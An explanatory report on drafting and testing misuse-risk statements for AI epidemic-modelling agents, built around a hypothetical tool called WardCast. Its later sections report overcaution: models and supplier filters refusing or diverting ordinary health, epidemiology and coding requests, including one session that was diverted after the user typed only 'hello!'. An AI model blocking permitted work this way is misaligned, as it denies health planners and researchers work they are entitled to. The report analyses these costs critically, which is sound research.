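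The 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so privacy in general is outside its scope, although the 2025 edition covered it. A developer therefore can't take privacy's absence from the 2026 list of risks as a sign that experts consider it minor.

If a model estimates a higher transmission rate for one district or ethnic group, others may blame the people in it, or officials may single them out for restrictions. The rate doesn't explain the difference, which could come from crowded housing or jobs that people can't do at home. Removing names doesn't prevent these harms, because they come from labeling the group. Yet the same estimate could help an agency send vaccines where they would prevent the most illness, so leaving groups out of the model can also do harm.

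A developer can reply that most planning questions don't need personal records. The Italian exercise compared four vaccination strategies using only age structure and average contacts. When a question does need more detail, modellers can sometimes use simulated people, as Los Alamos's EpiCast does, or keep the data and the language model on the agency's own computers. This reply works well for the published tools but fails once someone connects one to real records, so Samaei and colleagues want strict access controls on any version that uses such data.

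### Ranking the concerns

The evidence is strongest for misleading forecasts and poor studies, because researchers have seen modelling agents make serious errors in tests. Those tests covered unintentional error, so they provide little evidence about deliberate deception. The evidence for privacy harms is weaker. Agents have leaked private data in other settings, and re-identification is easy to demonstrate with arithmetic, but the published modelling agents hold hardly any personal data. The evidence is weakest for help with planning an attack. Researchers have studied this more carefully than the other two concerns, but they used general-purpose models and got mixed results. No published study has tested a modelling agent for this.

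Planning has the most harmful worst case of these misuses. GovAI estimates that its scenario, in which the annual chance of an epidemic rises by 0.85 percentage points, would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A misleading forecast could also lead to many deaths if a government relied on it. If a city planned for the low column in the hospital example and then faced the middle one, it would have prepared for only about half the bed-days it needed. A privacy breach can do lasting damage to the people it exposes, but it would rarely cause deaths on that scale.

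Misleading forecasts rank above privacy in both evidence and severity, while attack planning ranks last in evidence and first in severity. Multiplying probability by harm would combine the two rankings, but nobody has a credible estimate of how likely a modelling agent is to contribute to an attack. Without one, a developer who considers only the worst case may overlook the errors most likely to hurt people, and a developer who considers only documented problems would leave out attack planning.

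## Writing, testing and revising the risk statement

A developer has to fit all this into a short statement, and a reviewer has to decide whether the statement is good enough. The same six steps work for both of them:

1. State what the tool is for, what goes in and what comes out.
2. For each claim, name the part of the system it covers: the developer's own code, the backbone model or the whole installation.
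3. Name the misuse concerns that remain, including those that involve neither pathogen design nor laboratory guidance.
4. Give the evidence for each claim, or admit that there is none.
5. Choose safeguards for the remaining concerns, and work out what each safeguard cannot do.
6. List the changes that will require a new review.

Developers should name the concerns before choosing the safeguards. Otherwise they may be tempted to list the protections the software already has and then look for concerns to match.

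### An invented example

WardCast is a hypothetical modelling agent for a regional health department. Staff describe an outbreak of a respiratory disease in ordinary language and upload weekly counts of cases and hospital admissions. A backbone model chooses one of four compartmental models and fills in a configuration file. Tested library code runs the simulation, and the backbone model then drafts a report on how many beds the region will need. The agent cannot run any code outside that library. It can search the department's planning documents but not the web, and it holds no patient records. The developers run it on their own server, and only department staff have accounts.

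The developers' first draft of a risk statement is one sentence long:

> WardCast poses no significant risk of misuse because it does not design pathogens or provide laboratory guidance.

| Words in the draft | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "WardCast" | Unclear | Whether the name includes the backbone model |
| "no significant risk of misuse" | None | A threshold for "significant", and any test or estimate |
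| "because" | None | A reason to think that misuse requires one of the two excluded abilities |
| "does not design pathogens" | Good, for the developers' own code | A word about the backbone model |
| "or provide laboratory guidance" | Partial | A test of what happens when a user asks for it |

After some testing, the developers replace the sentence with this:

> WardCast turns weekly case counts and users' assumptions into projections of hospital demand. Our code accepts no genetic data and connects to no biological AI tools. The backbone model has general biological knowledge, so we block requests outside epidemic modelling. The block stopped all 300 off-topic test requests and 6 of 200 legitimate ones; we did not test determined attempts to evade it. We judge the added risk of misuse to be low, but have not measured whether WardCast could help someone plan harm. Our main concern is wrong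 or selectively reported forecasts, so every report lists its assumptions and an epidemiologist must approve it. We will review this statement if we change the backbone model or add web search, genetic data, patient records or biological tools.

The new statement still calls the risk low, but it now bases that judgement on what WardCast adds to the language models and free modelling software that people already have. A reader who disagrees can see which facts the developers relied on. The developers also admit that they have no measurement of how much WardCast helps with planning. No other developer of a modelling agent has published such a measurement either, so the admission need not make them look careless.

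### Testing the scope without publishing dangerous requests

Testers can check whether WardCast stays within its scope by using harmless requests, which lets the developers publish the test in full. WardCast is built for one task, so it should decline to help with a school experiment on yeast. If it replies with laboratory instructions, the developers can't claim that it gives no laboratory guidance. The 300 off-topic requests could include harmless laboratory questions, biology homework and requests for unrelated computer code. Some should come in the middle of a real modelling session, where a filter that checks only the first message would miss them.

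With no misses in 300 attempts, the true miss rate for requests like these is probably below 1%. The block rate for legitimate questions was 6 in 200, or 3%, with a plausible range of about 1.4% to 6.4%.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of error in a single number, Youden's J, which it calculates as the share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of benign requests it refuses. The same calculation for WardCast, with off-topic requests in place of dual-use ones, gives 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97. A filter that blocked everything would score 1 − 1 = 0, and so would one that blocked nothing.

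Counting refusals alone is misleading. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts, and refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, and a developer might reasonably want a model to answer some of them, so a high J does not prove good judgement either.

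To test how the backbone model's own safeguards handle dangerous requests, a developer needs dangerous prompts, which nobody should publish. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and kept the text private. They published their selection criteria, each model's results and a hash of every prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later obtains a prompt through approved channels can recalculate the hash to confirm that the wording is the same. Three of the 19 models refused only one of 75 attempts, so the choice of backbone model matters a good deal.

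Other groups restrict their material in similar ways. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) makes two of its 107 tasks public and restricts access to the full set. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 prompts that AI developers can use to test a model before releasing it. These tests cover biological research, so a good result would be some evidence about WardCast's backbone model but little evidence about whether WardCast keeps to epidemic modelling.

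Testing requests cannot reveal why somebody is asking. A request to project hospital demand reads the same whether it comes from a planner or from somebody who wants to mislead the public. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, describes the same gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders in his essay *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The screening's designers developed lists for what customers were ordering but did much less about what customers intended.

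### Matching safeguards to concerns

| Concern | Safeguard | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible or contradictory settings | Validated parameter ranges | Catch a permitted value that someone chose badly or dishonestly |
| Forecasts that nobody can check | Recorded assumptions and provenance | Show that the assumptions were right, or recover runs that a user deleted |
| False precision | Visible uncertainty | Cover possibilities that the modellers left out |
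| Wrong or slanted reports | Human review before publication | Keep up with unlimited output, or catch mistakes the reviewer would also make |
| Exposure of patients | Data protection | Stop people blaming a district or group for a high published rate |
| Use for other purposes | Limited tool access | Control modified copies, or other AI systems the user has |

Provenance is the record of where a result came from. Modellers have often failed to provide it. Gozzi and colleagues cite an audit in which only a small fraction of a sample of COVID-era modelling studies could be reproduced. The Epydemix framework records the provenance of every run, with a link to any earlier run it drew on, but it keeps these records on the user's own computer, where a dishonest user can delete the inconvenient ones. WardCast's developers can store the log on their server, where users can't change it, and include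 in every report the number of runs that preceded it.

A chart can show uncertainty and still understate it. In the Italian vaccination exercise, the hospital chart shows the middle result of 100 simulations with a shaded band that contains 90% of them. The band shows only how much the epidemic might vary by chance if every setting were correct. It leaves out the much larger effect of the vaccination rate, which the agent chose. Gozzi and colleagues also warn that the agent's report gives more digits than the assumptions support. It gives the transmission rate to seven significant figures, although the prompt described R0 only as approximately 2.5. WardCast should round its figures and print results for low, middle and high assumptions side by side, since in the earlier hospital example the estimate ranged from 38,000 to 113,000 bed-days depending on these assumptions.

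Human reviewers are most useful when a conclusion is plainly odd. Samaei and colleagues describe a test in which a single agent concluded that vaccinating the people with the most contacts could not suppress the disease. The agent had made a wrong assumption about how contacts were distributed, but it stated its conclusion with complete confidence. An epidemiologist would probably question that conclusion, because targeting well-connected people usually reduces the number of vaccinations needed.

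Reviewing every report would take too long. An agent that writes a report every 20 minutes produces 24 in an eight-hour day, and reviewing them at two hours each would take 48 hours. WardCast therefore needs a limit on how many reports staff can submit for approval, or the approval will become a formality.

If the department later adds patient records, it could keep them in a trusted research environment. Hanke and colleagues describe this as a closed platform where researchers can run code on sensitive data but cannot copy it. Custodians check the combined results before anyone takes them out. They could catch a table with one patient in a cell, but they could not stop the neighbours of a badly affected district from drawing unfair conclusions about it.

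### Changes that require a new review

If the developers replace the backbone model, they need to run both sets of test requests again. If they add open search, they would have to test what the agent finds and passes on. Linking the agent to a biological AI tool requires testing the two together, and using patient records requires a privacy review.

The supplier can also change how the backbone model behaves without renaming it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Results from testing an agent on Fable 5 in July would therefore have been out of date by mid-August. WardCast's developers should repeat a small set of tests on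 a schedule, even if they have changed nothing themselves.

They should also test a second backbone model in advance. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, and that access returned after a couple of weeks. A health department that relied on Fable 5 would have had to switch models at short notice, perhaps during an outbreak.

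Adding genetic data has the largest effect on the verdict. Suppose that WardCast 2 includes a module that reads the genome of a newly sequenced virus variant and predicts how easily it will spread. Staff would see the same hospital charts as before. But the second sentence of the risk statement would now be false, and the main reason for calling the risk low would be gone, because the software works out a biological property that users previously had to supply. The new statement might begin like this:

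> WardCast 2 includes a module that predicts from a virus variant's genome how easily the variant will spread. We have withdrawn our earlier judgement that the risk is low, pending a review of the module by independent biosecurity experts.

"Not yet assessed" is a better verdict than "high", because the module might predict badly or work only for one well-studied virus. Under the review Hanke and colleagues propose, the risk score would rise with the number and severity of the worrying capabilities, the range of pathogens they apply to and the sensitivity of the training data. It would also rise if the module outperformed existing open tools or the developers planned to release it openly.

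The developers would then have to name a near-term use in public health and explain why they couldn't get a similar benefit in a safer way. The developers of WardCast 2 might not be able to do this, because staff could enter transmissibility estimates that surveillance laboratories have already published. Staff would lose some warning time, and the reviewers would have to decide how much that loss matters.

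Hanke and colleagues suggest "if-then" commitments, which tie a safeguard to a test result before anyone knows the result. If the module goes ahead, WardCast's developers could promise to offer it only to approved users if its predictions prove accurate for viruses outside its training data.

The backbone model may also start refusing ordinary work. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, the model that ran the Epydemix studies, declined to screen 37 of 100 benign test sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Some refusals would be intended, since Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse general users who ask them to assess the pandemic potential of engineered organisms. But a filter for those requests might also block questions about natural variants. Some questions about sequences would need to be added to the 200 legitimate test questions.

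### The cost of too much caution

Before Samaei and colleagues reworded their questions, fewer than 30% of o3 runs finished. This is probably the closest thing to a measured refusal rate for epidemic modelling. Neighbouring fields have better figures. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 500 ordinary health questions to Fable 5 in the days after its launch. Fable 5 diverted 48.6% of the questions to the less capable model, including 68.0% of those about infectious disease, although Anthropic had said its safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The filter seemed to respond to vocabulary. It diverted 95% of the questions containing "survive" but none of those about treatment.

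People whose questions were diverted got a worse answer rather than none. The figures cover only four days in June. If the later 85% reduction applied evenly to the same questions, Fable 5 would divert about 36 of the 500, or 7%.

Epidemic modellers ran into the same filter. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling, which built the 2024 prototype assistant. The filter switched him to another model at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Rewording a question does not help when the switch happens at the start of a session. Patro, who maintains a widely used genomics program, asked Fable 5 to plan how to translate the program into another programming language, and the filter rejected the request at once.

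Anthropic defends the filter by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, and that its assessments found Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. This is a serious reason for a broad filter at launch, but it is less persuasive for a question about hospital beds. Anthropic has since narrowed the filter. After the August update, Fable 5 still diverted virology questions, and the company said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. The announcement does not mention epidemic modelling, so a developer would have to test whether the filter diverts those questions.

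Not every model behaves this way. *HealMed* (2026) reports that four models from OpenAI and Google each refused at most 0.44% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages combined. The highest rates in any single language were for GPT-4o in Zulu (2.0%) and Swahili (1.5%), which a health agency in Africa would want to know. The test counted only outright refusals, so it would have missed questions that were redirected to a weaker model.

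Refusals disrupt agents more than chatbots because one refusal can stop a whole study. If a filter blocks 3% of legitimate requests at random and a study needs ten of them, about 26% of studies will have at least one request blocked (1 − 0.97^10). Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of language model and agent software on biology tasks adapted from published research. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the tasks, and most refused legitimate tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. The suppliers' filters caused most of the refusals, blocking tasks before the model could reason about them. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

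Some researchers are training models to avoid epidemiology through unlearning, a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) includes a training example that uses an ordinary report on the spread of COVID-19 in South Korea. The desired response ignores the report and thanks the user for their interest in health. A model that responded this way to epidemiology in general would be useless to a health department.

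Restricting access to a tool can cause problems. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, notes that most academic groups can't afford to host a model for outside users or to check who those users are. Restrictions also make results harder to verify. When the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared without its code, other scientists complained that even the peer reviewers had not had access to the code, and that a limit of ten submissions a day prevented proper evaluation. Researchers had already spent time rebuilding the previous version as an open tool.

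WardCast's developers can avoid much of this by publishing the simulator and the configuration files while keeping the agent on their own server. Outsiders could then rerun any forecast without using the backbone model, the part with general biological knowledge.

### Review before development or safeguards at release

Hanke and colleagues argue for review before training partly because later protections are rare. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 such models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Developers are also under pressure to publish once a model works, and they can't recall a model after releasing it openly. Some protections, such as leaving sensitive data out of the training set, are possible only before training.

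Rivera, writing nine months earlier, puts more emphasis on whether a restriction is proportionate to the risk. He argues against restricting access to current biological design tools because experts have not agreed on which threats this should prevent. He also doubts that excluding data from training achieves much if the developer releases the model openly. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but soon after its release other people trained it further on such viruses. Hanke and colleagues accept that users can restore missing abilities in this way.

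The two proposals overlap. Rivera also wants some research to be reviewed before funding and before release, provided that the government defines the category narrowly. Hanke and colleagues also propose a narrow review, and they worry that slow reviews would drive work to places with less oversight. They concede that lead researchers would have to report their own projects, which could jeopardize their future funding, and that few people know enough about AI, biosecurity and national security to act as reviewers.

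Both proposals depend on a good trigger for review, and a trigger that is easy to apply can select the wrong tools. Rivera gives the example of the former US reporting threshold for biological models, which was 10^23 computing operations. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, exceeded it with 1.38 × 10^23. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and could arguably create greater hazards, used 2.14 × 10^20, roughly 470 times less than the threshold. A rule requiring review of any AI tool concerned with infectious disease would have a similar flaw, because it would cover the first version of WardCast but miss a protein-design program with no stated link to disease.

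The main disagreement is about how much experts need to settle before reviews or restrictions begin. Rivera is right that strict access rules need defined threats and tested thresholds, which mostly do not exist yet. But a list of worrying capabilities is enough to decide which projects should be discussed, and such lists already exist. Voluntary early review can therefore start now, while mandatory restrictions wait for better evidence.

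Neither proposal calls for a formal biosecurity review of the original WardCast. A check at release makes sense there, because its developers trained no biological model and can test how the backbone model behaves only once the system works. WardCast 2 should be reviewed before anyone builds the sequence module, while the developers can still choose published estimates instead without discarding finished work.
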